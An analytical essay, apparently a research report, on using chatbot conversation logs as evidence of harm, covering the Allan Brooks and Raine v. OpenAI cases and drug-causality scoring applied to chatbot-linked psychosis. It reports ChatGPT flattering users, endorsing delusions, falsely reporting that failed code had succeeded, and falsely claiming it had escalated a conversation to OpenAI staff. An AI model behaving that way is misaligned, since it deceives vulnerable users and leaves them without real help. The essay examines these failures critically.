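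The date matters too. The same study compared API tests of GPT-5 from August and October 2025. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, as good behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, and the August results came from an earlier project. But GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two dates, which makes a difference in method a less likely explanation.

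When a company retires a chatbot, nobody can test a log from it on the original product. OpenAI, for example, plans to retire most custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users have set up with their own instructions and files) on 11 December 2026, according to its *GPTs in ChatGPT*.

Missing conversation history may be the biggest problem. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks in 2025 developing a worthless mathematical theory with ChatGPT. When he described it to Gemini in a new chat, the reply put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". *The New York Times* later gave a Gemini model excerpts from his conversation with ChatGPT and had it write the next reply. That reply endorsed his supposed breakthroughs, much as ChatGPT's had. The two chats may have used different versions of Gemini, but the newspaper's explanation is convincing. Brooks had given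 Gemini the whole implausible story at once, with no earlier messages supporting it.

A company that has kept the old model and the complete input could run a better test by calculating how much probability the model assigned to each word of the disputed reply. An extremely improbable passage would suggest tampering. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because they don't have the models.

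### Reconstructions from memory

People tend to remember the gist of a conversation much better than its wording. In 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser published a study of John Dean, a White House lawyer who had described his meetings with President Nixon to the Senate during the Watergate scandal. Nixon had recorded the meetings without Dean's knowledge. Neisser compared the testimony with transcripts of two meetings and found that Dean had got much of the wording wrong and overstated his own role. Dean was still right about the most important fact, that Nixon knew of the cover-up.

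A log reconstructed from memory is likely to be more reliable about the gist of a conversation than about who said what. A user may correctly remember that the chatbot praised his theory for weeks, but be wrong about who first called it revolutionary. That detail often determines whether the chatbot introduced a delusion or agreed with one. Chatbot conversations can also be extremely long, and the user may have been short of sleep, intoxicated or psychotic at the time. News stories and other people's accounts can later supply phrases that the user mistakes for memories.

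Brooks's case shows that memory can also be fairly accurate. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he had written to ChatGPT, "You made my mental health 2,000 times worse." The newspaper's account of his log contains nearly the same phrase, "mental health 2000x worse". But nobody could remember the rest of the log's million words as well. This message was short and angry, it came at the most dramatic moment of the story, and Brooks had his log and months of interviews to remind him.

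Surviving fragments can make a reconstruction much stronger. Friends may have screenshots that the user sent at the time, and emails or calendar entries can establish the dates. A reconstruction should mark which words come from such fragments and which from memory. Quotation marks around remembered sentences falsely suggest that the wording is exact.

### What Allan Brooks's export made it possible to check

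Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* asked Brooks for his entire ChatGPT history. According to their article, republished by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, they received a conversation about his theory that lasted 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 and filled more than 3,000 pages. Brooks wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

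It started when his eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi, and he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. ChatGPT began calling his ideas about numbers "revolutionary". It later told him they could break the encryption that protects global payments, and he tried to warn the US National Security Agency and other bodies.

With the export, the reporters could test Brooks's story. He remembered having doubts, and the log showed that he had asked for a reality check more than 50 times and been reassured each time. Without the log, a sceptic could have assumed that he had told the chatbot to play along. His older chats were about recipes, his dog and his divorce, and they showed the reporters how he normally used ChatGPT.

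They also sent sections to specialists. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, identified the point early in the conversation where ChatGPT's tone changed from fairly accurate to flattering. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, was unconvinced by the formulas and code. ChatGPT had begun by writing real programs to crack the encryption, and when those failed, it falsely reported success. A few screenshots of the claimed success would not have shown the failed attempts before it.

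Even so, few people could read all of it. The reporters read hundreds of pages themselves, used AI systems to find themes and summarise each day's exchanges, and wrote code to check their statistics. This was sensible for more than 5,000 exchanges, but the summaries could have missed things.

Even with the complete log, it was unclear whether Brooks had been ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". His therapist, who began seeing him in July, after the episode was over, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The therapist knew less about the conversation than Vasan but had met Brooks. Neither had examined him during the episode, which would have been a better basis for a diagnosis than reading a transcript.

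Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, then studied the full log. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that his main discovery concerned what happened after Brooks realised that the theory was false and wanted to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT told Brooks that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted from the session. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that when Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT said it had also triggered a moderation flag manually.

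ChatGPT's claims were false. It could not start a human review or see OpenAI's system for flagging conversations. But it was so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. The log was proof that ChatGPT made the claims, but proving them false required knowledge of OpenAI's systems.

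Adler also looked at Brooks's correspondence with OpenAI's support staff, which would not appear in a chat log. Brooks had described the psychological harm and sent excerpts. He got mostly generic replies, including advice about personalisation settings, but one employee wrote that the case showed a "critical failure" in the company's safeguards.

Brooks supplied the export himself, so he could have altered it, but this seems very unlikely. His friend Louis, who had received messages and a screenshot as it happened, confirmed much of the story. OpenAI also treated the conversation as real. When Fortune asked about Adler's findings, a spokesperson replied that "these interactions were with an earlier version of ChatGPT". Brooks has since sued OpenAI as part of a coordinated proceeding in California, according to the Tech Justice Law Project. He now has a financial interest in how people read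 the log, but he gave it to the newspaper before he sued, and the lawsuit may give his lawyers access to OpenAI's copy.

### When a chatbot confesses

Users who recover from a delusion often ask the chatbot what it did to them, and the answer can be dramatic. The headline of *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* (Abdullahi, 2025) quotes one such answer, "I Manipulated. I Lied.", from the case of an accountant named Eugene Torres. Brooks also got ChatGPT to write, after a long exchange, that none of his discoveries were real.

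A chatbot's confession that it manipulated a user is not evidence of how the chatbot worked. A language model produces the confession in the same way as any other reply, by continuing the text of the conversation. After a user has written several angry messages accusing it of manipulation, an apology that accepts the accusation is a likely continuation, and sycophancy makes it even more likely. The model has no access to records of its training or to the company's design decisions. It does have the text of the conversation, which anyone with the log can also read.

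In Brooks's log, for example, ChatGPT insisted that "the work is sound" shortly before the confession. Afterward, it gave a detailed but false account of how it was reporting itself to OpenAI. Anyone who treats the confession as inside knowledge would have to explain why ChatGPT invented the account of the reporting system at almost the same time.

A chatbot's confession can still be correct. Brooks's theory was worthless, but the evidence for that came from Tao and from the failed programs. If a chatbot says it flattered a user, the earlier messages will show whether it did. The confession can't establish that the chatbot intended to deceive, that the company gave it secret instructions, or that it affected the user's mind.

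The confession matters differently for judging the chatbot's conduct. A distressed man asked for help in reporting a problem. ChatGPT assured him that people at OpenAI would read his conversation, so he might reasonably have stopped trying to reach anyone else.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August (*Raine v. OpenAI*) and included his ChatGPT logs as evidence. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to end his life (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

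OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of its main points, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. In a public statement, OpenAI said that the family had quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, saying that it wanted to limit how much sensitive material it made public.

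OpenAI also chose which excerpts to quote in its filing. According to the TechCrunch article *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, reporters could not check either side's selection against the full transcripts. OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called it amazing that the company would blame Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

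Both sides could be right about what the log contains, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous help in other messages. The figure of 100 means little unless we know how many of Adam's messages called for a referral and what ChatGPT wrote in its other replies. Even if the family's excerpts are accurate, context could change their meaning, for example if Adam had presented a request as fiction. People would still disagree about whether ChatGPT should have complied in that case.

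OpenAI's argument is weaker when it draws a conclusion about cause from the chat history, because nobody can tell from the transcripts what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. The same limit applies to the family's claim that ChatGPT led to his death. The transcripts can still show that Adam reported earlier suicidal thoughts, which is important and which a short selection might hide.

The parents' *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and demands a jury trial. Many more lawsuits against OpenAI have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. For outsiders, the best outcome in a case like this would be for both sides to agree on a complete transcript and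 for an independent expert to report on it without publishing the teenager's private messages.

### Consent and other people's privacy

A more complete log reveals more about people who never agreed to share it. Brooks's history covered his divorce, his three sons and his friends' part in his plans. He gave *The New York Times* permission to send parts of it to experts. Louis agreed to an interview and asked the newspaper to leave out his surname, but an ex-wife or child mentioned in such a log would usually not get those choices.

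The privacy risk depends on how a user shares a log. Anyone who has a link from a personal ChatGPT account can open it and pass it on. Deleting the link stops further access but does not remove copies people have already saved. OpenAI advises users to keep health information out of shared content, and following that advice would exclude most conversations relevant to chatbot harm. Sending an export privately to a researcher is safer, although the file may contain years of unrelated chats.

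The Human Line Project removed identifying details from some of the logs Moore and colleagues studied, with the users' consent, before the researchers saw them. The researchers therefore could not check the missing names, places and dates against other records. A trusted organisation could address this by keeping the original and comparing it with the edited copy when a dispute arises.

Consent is most difficult when the user was ill or has died. A person in a manic state may hand over all their logs and regret it a month later, so a researcher should ask again after recovery. Relatives can provide the logs of someone who has died, and some of the logs in Moore and colleagues' study came from family members. The family may have good reasons to share the logs, but the person may have confided in the chatbot because he did not want his family to know.

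## Whether one case can show that the chatbot caused the harm

Even a complete and genuine log doesn't show why a user became ill. Drug safety specialists face the same problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, and have developed standard ways to judge a single case. Applying those methods to a chatbot case helps even when the answer is unclear, because it shows which facts are missing.

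### Two ways to judge a case

Specialists don't agree on the best method for judging whether a drug caused an adverse reaction. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, cite a review that had found 34 such methods by 2008. Two are used frequently.

The first is the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish drug safety body. An assessor reads the case and picks one of six categories, with guidance that deliberately leaves a lot to judgement. Medsafe's *Adverse Reaction Reporting* (2013), from New Zealand's medicines regulator, describes nearly identical categories:

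| Category | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, and no other illness, medicine or substance could explain the event. The patient improved after stopping the medicine and, if restarting was appropriate, the event came back. The event is a known effect of the medicine or is clearly identifiable. |
| Probable | The timing fits, another cause is unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping. |
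| Possible | The timing fits, but another illness or substance could also explain the event, or details such as dates are missing. |
| Unlikely | The timing makes the medicine an improbable cause. Something else may explain the event. |
| Unclassified | The assessor needs more data. |
| Unclassifiable | The data are too thin or contradictory, and nobody can get more. |

The second method is the Naranjo scale, which Claudio Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published in 1981. The assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points:

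| Question | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event come after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Did the event come back when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Could something else have caused the event on its own? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
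| 6. Did the event come back on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Was the event worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

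LiverTox, a US government reference on liver damage from medicines, gives detailed instructions that make several of the questions stricter than they look. An assessor should not give the point for question 3 if the patient improved because of another treatment. Question 5 earns two points only if a full evaluation has ruled out other causes, though a risk factor alone does not count as another cause. If several medicines are suspected, the assessor normally scores each one separately and blames the one with the highest total.

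A recent case of psychosis during drug treatment shows how much can depend on a single answer. Hariri (2026), in *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia*, describes a 27-year-old soldier who developed delusions of persecution about three and a half months into treatment. One of his medicines was cycloserine, an antibiotic that doctors have long known can cause psychosis. His brain scans were normal and a drug test was negative. Hariri's total is 4, or "possible", because his other medicines might have been responsible. If she had been able to exclude them, the total would have been 7, or "probable". (The abstract gives a score of 5 and calls it "possible", although 5 counts as "probable" on the scale.)

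Even the score of 4 may be too high. Hariri gives a point for improvement after the soldier stopped cycloserine, because his symptom score was 25 two days later, down from 52. But the 52 was recorded four weeks earlier, and he had been taking increasing doses of olanzapine for most of that time. So even with a drug known to cause psychosis, a fairly well-documented case may be rated no higher than "possible".

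### Stopping and restarting the suspected cause

Questions 3 and 4 of the Naranjo scale are about dechallenge (stopping the suspected cause) and rechallenge (reintroducing it). Improvement after dechallenge is fairly weak evidence on its own, because many illnesses pass without treatment and doctors usually change other things at the same time. A person who arrives in hospital with psychosis will usually get an antipsychotic, a regular bedtime and a break from whatever was happening at home.

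Rechallenge is more informative, because a coincidence would have to happen twice. But it is rare, since few doctors would deliberately restart a drug that may have made someone psychotic. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of a positive rechallenge in only 0.4% of reports in the FDA's database for 2024 (6,228 of 1,484,350).

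Rechallenge may be more common with chatbots than with drugs because people go back to chatbots without asking a doctor. It is harder to interpret, because a returning user may get a different model and will have different conversations, whereas a tablet restarted at the same dose is the same exposure. Stopping is also harder to interpret than with a drug, which leaves the body. A user who has come to believe that he is a prophet can go on believing it without further messages, so a delusion that continues after he stops doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause.

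### How often assessors agree

A verdict on one case is unreliable if another assessor would have reached a different one. Mouton and colleagues had four experienced assessors in Cape Town judge 48 suspected drug reactions. For each case, two assessors used the WHO-UMC system and two used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions. The pairs using WHO-UMC chose the same category in 34 cases (a kappa of 0.61), compared with only 22 for the pairs using the Liverpool tool (a kappa of 0.27). The Liverpool tool's lower agreement is surprising, because fixed questions ought to leave less room for opinion.

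Agreement between raters using the Naranjo scale varies widely. According to LiverTox, kappa was between 0.64 and 0.71 when three of the scale's developers assessed 63 cases. When two reviewers in Spain used it on 225 suspected liver injuries, kappa was 0.17, and they agreed on 45% of the cases.

Published case reports also tend to be the more persuasive ones. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors judged 37 reports from a pharmacy journal, and only one of their 259 verdicts was "unlikely". The doctors who wrote the reports had rated 29 of the 37 reactions "probable" and none "unlikely". Doctors have little reason to write up a case in which the drug probably didn't cause the reaction, and the same is likely true of cases involving chatbots.

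Researchers have begun to test language models as assessors, mainly because regulators receive more reports than experts can read carefully. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) reports that the FDA alone received over two million in 2025. Small medical models did poorly in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026), where the best of them matched the experts' final category in 64% of cases.

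Ha and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5, on 337 drug-reaction pairs. The highest agreement between a model and the experts was a kappa of 0.641. The three experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.762, but only after they had discussed their disagreements on practice cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best overall results, chose "possible" for only 28% of the pairs that the experts had put in that category. Most chatbot cases would probably belong there, so this is a serious weakness in automating the work.

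Lopez and colleagues report 79.4% agreement with experts for a system of four AI agents using the Naranjo scale. That figure probably overstates how well the system performs. A junior assessor converted the agents' written reasoning into points, and a junior assessor, apparently the same one, had drafted the expert scores. Agreement was weakest on question 5, about other possible causes (kappa 0.269). On questions 4 and 6 to 9, every pair scored zero in both sets, so half of the scale added no points to either. Newer models may be better at weighing other causes, but they still can't assess the result of a rechallenge if nobody recorded one.

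### Ms. A's two episodes

Ms. A's case, reported by Pierre and colleagues, is a good one to score because it includes a chat log, a recovery and a relapse. She was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, generalised anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She took 150 mg a day of venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and 40 mg a day of methylphenidate, a stimulant. She had never been psychotic or manic before. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder. She had worked with language models and understood how they functioned, but had not used a chatbot before.

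She started using GPT-4o after being on call left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". Some of her questions were mundane, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had made an AI copy of himself for her to discover. She spent another sleepless night on this, giving ChatGPT more details about him, pressing it to "unlock" information and telling it to use "magical realism energy".

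The log contains both warnings and encouragement. ChatGPT told her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. It also produced a long list of traces he had left online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

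Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and jumping between ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. The doctors withheld methylphenidate, tapered venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. She improved on the third, cariprazine, and took clonazepam when she needed help sleeping. Her delusions were gone when she left, seven days after admission. The diagnosis was "unspecified psychosis", with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.

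After she went home, her psychiatrist stopped cariprazine and restarted both of her earlier medicines. She went back to ChatGPT, named it "Alfred" after Batman's butler, and asked it to act as a therapist. She also had long conversations with it about a relationship, "to see if the boy liked me". By then her account had moved to GPT-5. Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She went back into hospital, restarted cariprazine and left after three days without persistent delusions. She planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

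Pierre and colleagues think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep and overactivity. They also mention her own description of a long-standing tendency to "magical thinking".

### Scoring ChatGPT

The table scores ChatGPT as the suspected cause of the first episode and treats the second episode as a rechallenge. The strict column gives a point only where the evidence is clear. The generous column counts unclear evidence against ChatGPT.

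| Question | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | 0: the published cases leave the cause open | +1: several detailed reports now exist |
| 2. Came after first use | 0: she may already have believed her brother had left something for her to find | +2: the full psychosis came after she started using ChatGPT |
| 3. Improved after stopping | 0: she was taking antipsychotics | +1: her delusions went away in hospital |
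| 4. Came back after restarting | 0: too many other things had changed | +2: she relapsed after going back to ChatGPT |
| 5. Other causes | −1: the stimulant, sleep loss or a mood disorder | 0: nobody established that any of these was enough on its own |
| 6. Placebo | 0: not tested | 0: not tested |
| 7. Toxic level | 0: does not apply | 0: does not apply |
| 8. Dose | 0: no record of hours of use | 0: no record of hours of use |
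| 9. Earlier similar reaction | 0: she had never used a chatbot | 0: she had never used a chatbot |
| 10. Objective evidence | 0: delusions are something a patient reports | +1: hospital staff observed her condition |
| **Total** | **−1 (doubtful)** | **7 (probable)** |

The strict answer to question 10 follows Lopez and colleagues, who instructed their system to class all psychiatric disorders as subjective symptoms. The generous answer follows LiverTox, where direct observation by a qualified person is enough.

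The same facts therefore support anything from "doubtful" to "probable". An even more generous assessor could reach 9, or "definite", by treating the stimulant and the lost sleep as risk factors rather than causes, which would make question 5 worth two points. This would misuse the scale, because nobody had ruled out either as a cause, but the wording about risk factors makes it an easy mistake.

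### Scoring the stimulant

Methylphenidate is the obvious alternative explanation for Ms. A's psychosis, since stimulants are a recognised risk factor. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González lists both methylphenidate and sleep deprivation among her risk factors.

| Question | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | +1: psychosis is a known side effect of stimulants | +1: same reason |
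| 2. Came after first use | +2: she was already taking it when she fell ill | +2: same reason |
| 3. Improved after stopping | 0: she was taking antipsychotics | +1: her delusions went away while doctors withheld it |
| 4. Came back after restarting | 0: too many other things had changed | +2: she relapsed after restarting it |
| 5. Other causes | −1: sleep loss, a mood disorder or ChatGPT | 0: nobody established that any of these was enough on its own |
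| 6. Placebo | 0: not tested | 0: not tested |
| 7. Toxic level | 0: no blood level given | 0: no blood level given |
| 8. Dose | 0: no comparison of doses | 0: no comparison of doses |
| 9. Earlier similar reaction | 0: none recorded | 0: none recorded |
| 10. Objective evidence | 0: delusions are something a patient reports | +1: hospital staff observed her condition |
| **Total** | **2 (possible)** | **7 (probable)** |

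On the generous scoring, ChatGPT and methylphenidate tie at 7. On the strict scoring, methylphenidate is ahead by three points, and LiverTox's rule would make it the likely cause. But it gets one of those points because doctors have known about stimulants for longer, and the other two because she was clearly taking it before she became ill. Neither fact shows what caused her psychosis that week. If anything, her having taken methylphenidate before without becoming psychotic is slight evidence against it, and the scale has no question about that.

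The tie was bound to happen. If a patient stops two things together and restarts them together, the answers to questions 3 and 4 will be the same for both. In Ms. A's case at least five things changed between the episodes:

| Factor | Before the first episode | In hospital | Before the second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o, through a sleepless night | Apparently stopped | GPT-5, with long conversations |
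| Methylphenidate | Taking it | Withheld | Restarted |
| Venlafaxine | Taking it | Tapered | Restarted |
| Sleep | Very little | Medicine available to help | Little, because of air travel |
| Antipsychotic | None | Cariprazine | Stopped |

Venlafaxine and lost sleep would get the same points on questions 3 and 4 as the other two suspected causes. Stopping cariprazine could also explain the relapse on its own. Restarting methylphenidate while Ms. A kept taking cariprazine and stayed off ChatGPT would have helped to separate these factors.

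The factors may also have worked together. A stimulant can keep a person awake, a chatbot gives her something to do all night, and the lost sleep makes strange ideas more convincing. LiverTox includes interactions among the things assessors should consider, but a separate total for each suspected cause can't represent a joint cause.

The WHO-UMC system gives a less precise but better answer for this case. It classes both ChatGPT and methylphenidate as "possible" causes, because for each, the timing fits and something else could explain the illness.

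### What the relapse says about the chatbot

Pierre and colleagues write that Ms. A's second set of delusions "arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT", which they say supports the view that the chatbot's role might be "more coincidental than causal". This makes the generous score hard to defend.

How to score Ms. A's relapse depends on the suspected cause. If it is chatbot use of any kind, the relapse earns two points on question 4, because her illness returned when she resumed the exposure. If it is encouragement from the chatbot, she became ill again with little of it, which suggests that lost sleep, her medicines or an underlying illness could make her psychotic without a chatbot's encouragement. Without those two points, the generous total would fall from 7 to 5, the lowest score that counts as "probable".

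The remark doesn't show that ChatGPT played no part in the first episode. Ms. A had already had the delusion about her brother before the second episode, and an old belief may return with less encouragement than a new one needs to form. Long conversations with "Alfred" could also have kept her awake or kept her mind on the subject, even if none of the replies were bad. There is also little evidence for "largely", because Pierre and colleagues quote the log from before the first admission but no messages from before the second, and the description of GPT-5 as "much harder to manipulate" comes from Ms. A herself.

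They are more confident about the first episode, writing that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions. The log supports the view that ChatGPT encouraged her, but it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT helped form the delusions, since she came to the chat with the idea that her brother had left something for her to find.

### Questions that do not fit a chatbot

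Questions 6, 7 and 8 of the Naranjo scale all scored zero in Ms. A's case, and they would usually score zero for any chatbot. Together they can add three points, so without them the highest possible total falls from 13 to 10. If the person has never used a chatbot before, question 9 can't add a point either, and the maximum is 9. A rating of "definite" would then require the most favourable answer to every remaining question.

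A chatbot placebo would have to let the user talk for just as long without flattering them or endorsing delusions. Ms. A's move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was roughly a switch to such a placebo, if her account of how the models differed is right. But she knew the model had changed, and too much else changed at the same time.

A chat log is the closest equivalent to a blood test for a drug, because it shows what the chatbot told the user. It can't show whether the user received a harmful amount of flattery, because nobody knows how much is dangerous or for whom.

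The most obvious substitute for dose is hours of use. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history and no drug misuse who began asking a chatbot for emotional support. Over about a year, her use grew from occasional to several hours a day, often late at night. She noticed that its replies resembled what she wanted to hear from her husband, and came to believe that he was secretly writing them. Later she felt that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them.

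Her chatbot use and her illness grew together, and either could have increased the other. There could have been a dose effect, but she also believed her husband was hidden in the chatbot, which gave her a strong reason to spend more time with it. She was also short of sleep, unhappy in her marriage, caring for a sick toddler and under pressure to return to work. Treuer and Incze accept that they can't establish a cause. Her treatment combined an antipsychotic, more sleep, psychotherapy and less chatbot use, so her recovery doesn't help to identify what caused the illness.

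Hours of use are also a poor measure of exposure, because they don't distinguish a conversation about recipes from one in which the chatbot tells the user that he is a prophet. An investigator with the log could count the replies that endorse the delusion and check whether symptoms grew after weeks with many such replies. A single total for the whole conversation would hide this pattern, since Morrin and colleagues describe people drifting towards delusions over days or weeks.

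Checking the order of events requires evidence from outside the chat of when symptoms began, such as texts to friends, missed shifts or sleep records from a watch. Without it, an investigator can only date a symptom from the user's first mention of it in the chat, which may be long after it began. According to López González, doctors at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. This should make the order of events easier to check.

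The order of events can also rule out the chatbot as a cause of part of the harm. Shah and Morrin report that their patient's conversation began after the event at which he took psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. The conversation could not have led him to take those drugs, although it could have affected what he did next.

A third substitute is to check whether an idea appears first in the user's messages or in the chatbot's. In Ms. A's log, the search for her brother appears first in her messages, and the "digital resurrection tools" appear first in ChatGPT's. The most informative pattern would be a specific detail that the chatbot invented and the patient later repeated to a doctor as fact. This would be good evidence that the chatbot shaped the delusion, but not that it caused the illness, since someone who was already psychotic could adopt the detail just as easily. The test can also mislead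 if any chats are missing.

### Causing, triggering, worsening and colouring an illness

The claim that a chatbot caused harm can mean several things, which differ in what would have happened to the person without the chatbot. Each meaning needs different evidence.

| Role | Without the chatbot | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The person would have stayed well | No earlier symptoms or other adequate cause, and years of good health after stopping |
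| Triggering | The person would probably have become ill later, or after some other stress | A known vulnerability, and a clear change soon after intense use began |
| Worsening | The person would have been ill anyway, but less severely or for less time | Symptoms before the chats, then a change that follows particular replies |
| Colouring | The illness would have been the same, with different delusions | A chatbot in the delusion, but no change in the illness when use rises or stops |

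Doctors and researchers classify the chatbot's possible roles in slightly different ways. Bergson and colleagues, for instance, sorted their patients by whether the chatbot was a catalyst, amplifier, coauthor or object of the delusion.

In practice, it is nearly impossible to tell from one patient whether a chatbot caused an illness or triggered one the patient was already vulnerable to, because the vulnerability may not show until later. Aquilina's 13-year-old patient looked at first like a girl with no psychotic illness who had become manic while using a chatbot. A report written in the first month would have made the chatbot look more important, because it would have missed her later depressive episode and possibly the diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Aquilina also lists earlier anxiety and depression as predisposing factors, and school pressure and romantic rejection as precipitating ones.

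Worsening is easier to show, especially when the chatbot affects something a doctor can measure. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas suggest that "Noah" prolonged their patient's psychosis indirectly, by encouraging him to skip his tablets. A doctor could check each step separately. A log would show the advice, and a blood test for paliperidone might have shown whether he was taking the drug. If both supported the explanation, a doctor could be fairly confident that he had missed doses after the chatbot encouraged him to, though he might have skipped them anyway.

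Sceptics have colouring in mind when they point to delusions about radio and television. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* groups chatbots with these earlier media but adds that a fluent, responsive system can seem authoritative or personal in a way that they could not. Ms. A's belief that ChatGPT was taking over her phone fits colouring well, because people had similar fears about their phones before chatbots existed.

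ChatGPT's role in her first episode is harder to classify. It did more than appear in the delusion. It reassured her and supplied new details while she was becoming convinced, so it most plausibly worsened the episode. It could also have triggered the episode, but so could the lost sleep or the stimulant. The claim that she would have stayed well without ChatGPT is the weakest, because she later relapsed with little encouragement from it.

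### What a convincing case would look like

A convincing case that a chatbot made a healthy person psychotic would begin with someone who had no psychiatric history, took no stimulants or recreational drugs, and was sleeping normally, according to a watch or phone rather than memory. The person would have a full export from every chatbot they used, including their instructions and deleted chats. In the exported chats, the chatbot would introduce a specific false belief that the person had never mentioned and at first doubted. Friends' messages from the same weeks would show the belief growing, and any loss of sleep would come later.

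The person would then stop using the chatbot and recover before taking an antipsychotic. Nearly every published case lacks this step because doctors give psychotic patients medication. Some weeks later, the person would go back to the same chatbot without telling anyone, and the delusion would return with no other change in medicines, sleep or stress. Nobody could ethically arrange this, but it could happen on its own. Doctors would also need to follow the person for several years to see whether bipolar disorder or schizophrenia appeared without any chatbot use.

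Such a case would score 9 on the Naranjo scale, the minimum for "definite": one point for earlier reports, two for timing, one for recovery, two for relapse, two for the absence of other causes and one for observation by doctors. Without the relapse it would score 7. The first such case ever published could score only 8, because the point on question 1 requires earlier conclusive reports.

No published case comes close to showing that a chatbot caused the harm. Allan Brooks had the complete chat log, but the professionals who commented on his case disagreed about whether he was ever psychotic. Ms. A was certainly psychotic, but too many other things could have caused her psychosis.

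A narrower claim needs much less evidence. To show that a chatbot led a patient to refuse treatment, a doctor would need a dated log showing that the patient was willing to take the medicine, that the chatbot advised against it, and that the patient then refused, citing that advice. Shah and Morrin's case includes the advice, the refusal and the reason. But it has no record that the man would otherwise have accepted olanzapine, and many people in a manic state refuse medication without consulting a chatbot.

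## What many reports show when they are added up

A few hundred similar cases might show what caused an illness, even though a single case seldom does. Drug regulators therefore collect huge numbers of reports, most of them too thin to settle anything alone, and look for harms reported unusually often with one product. People who collect chatbot stories often reason similarly, but they lack most of what makes the method work for drugs.

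### How drug regulators find a signal

The best-known collection is the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), whose data the FDA moved into a new system called AEMS on 11 March 2026. According to Lopez and colleagues, FAERS received at least two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011. Regulators use statistics to decide which reports to read first.

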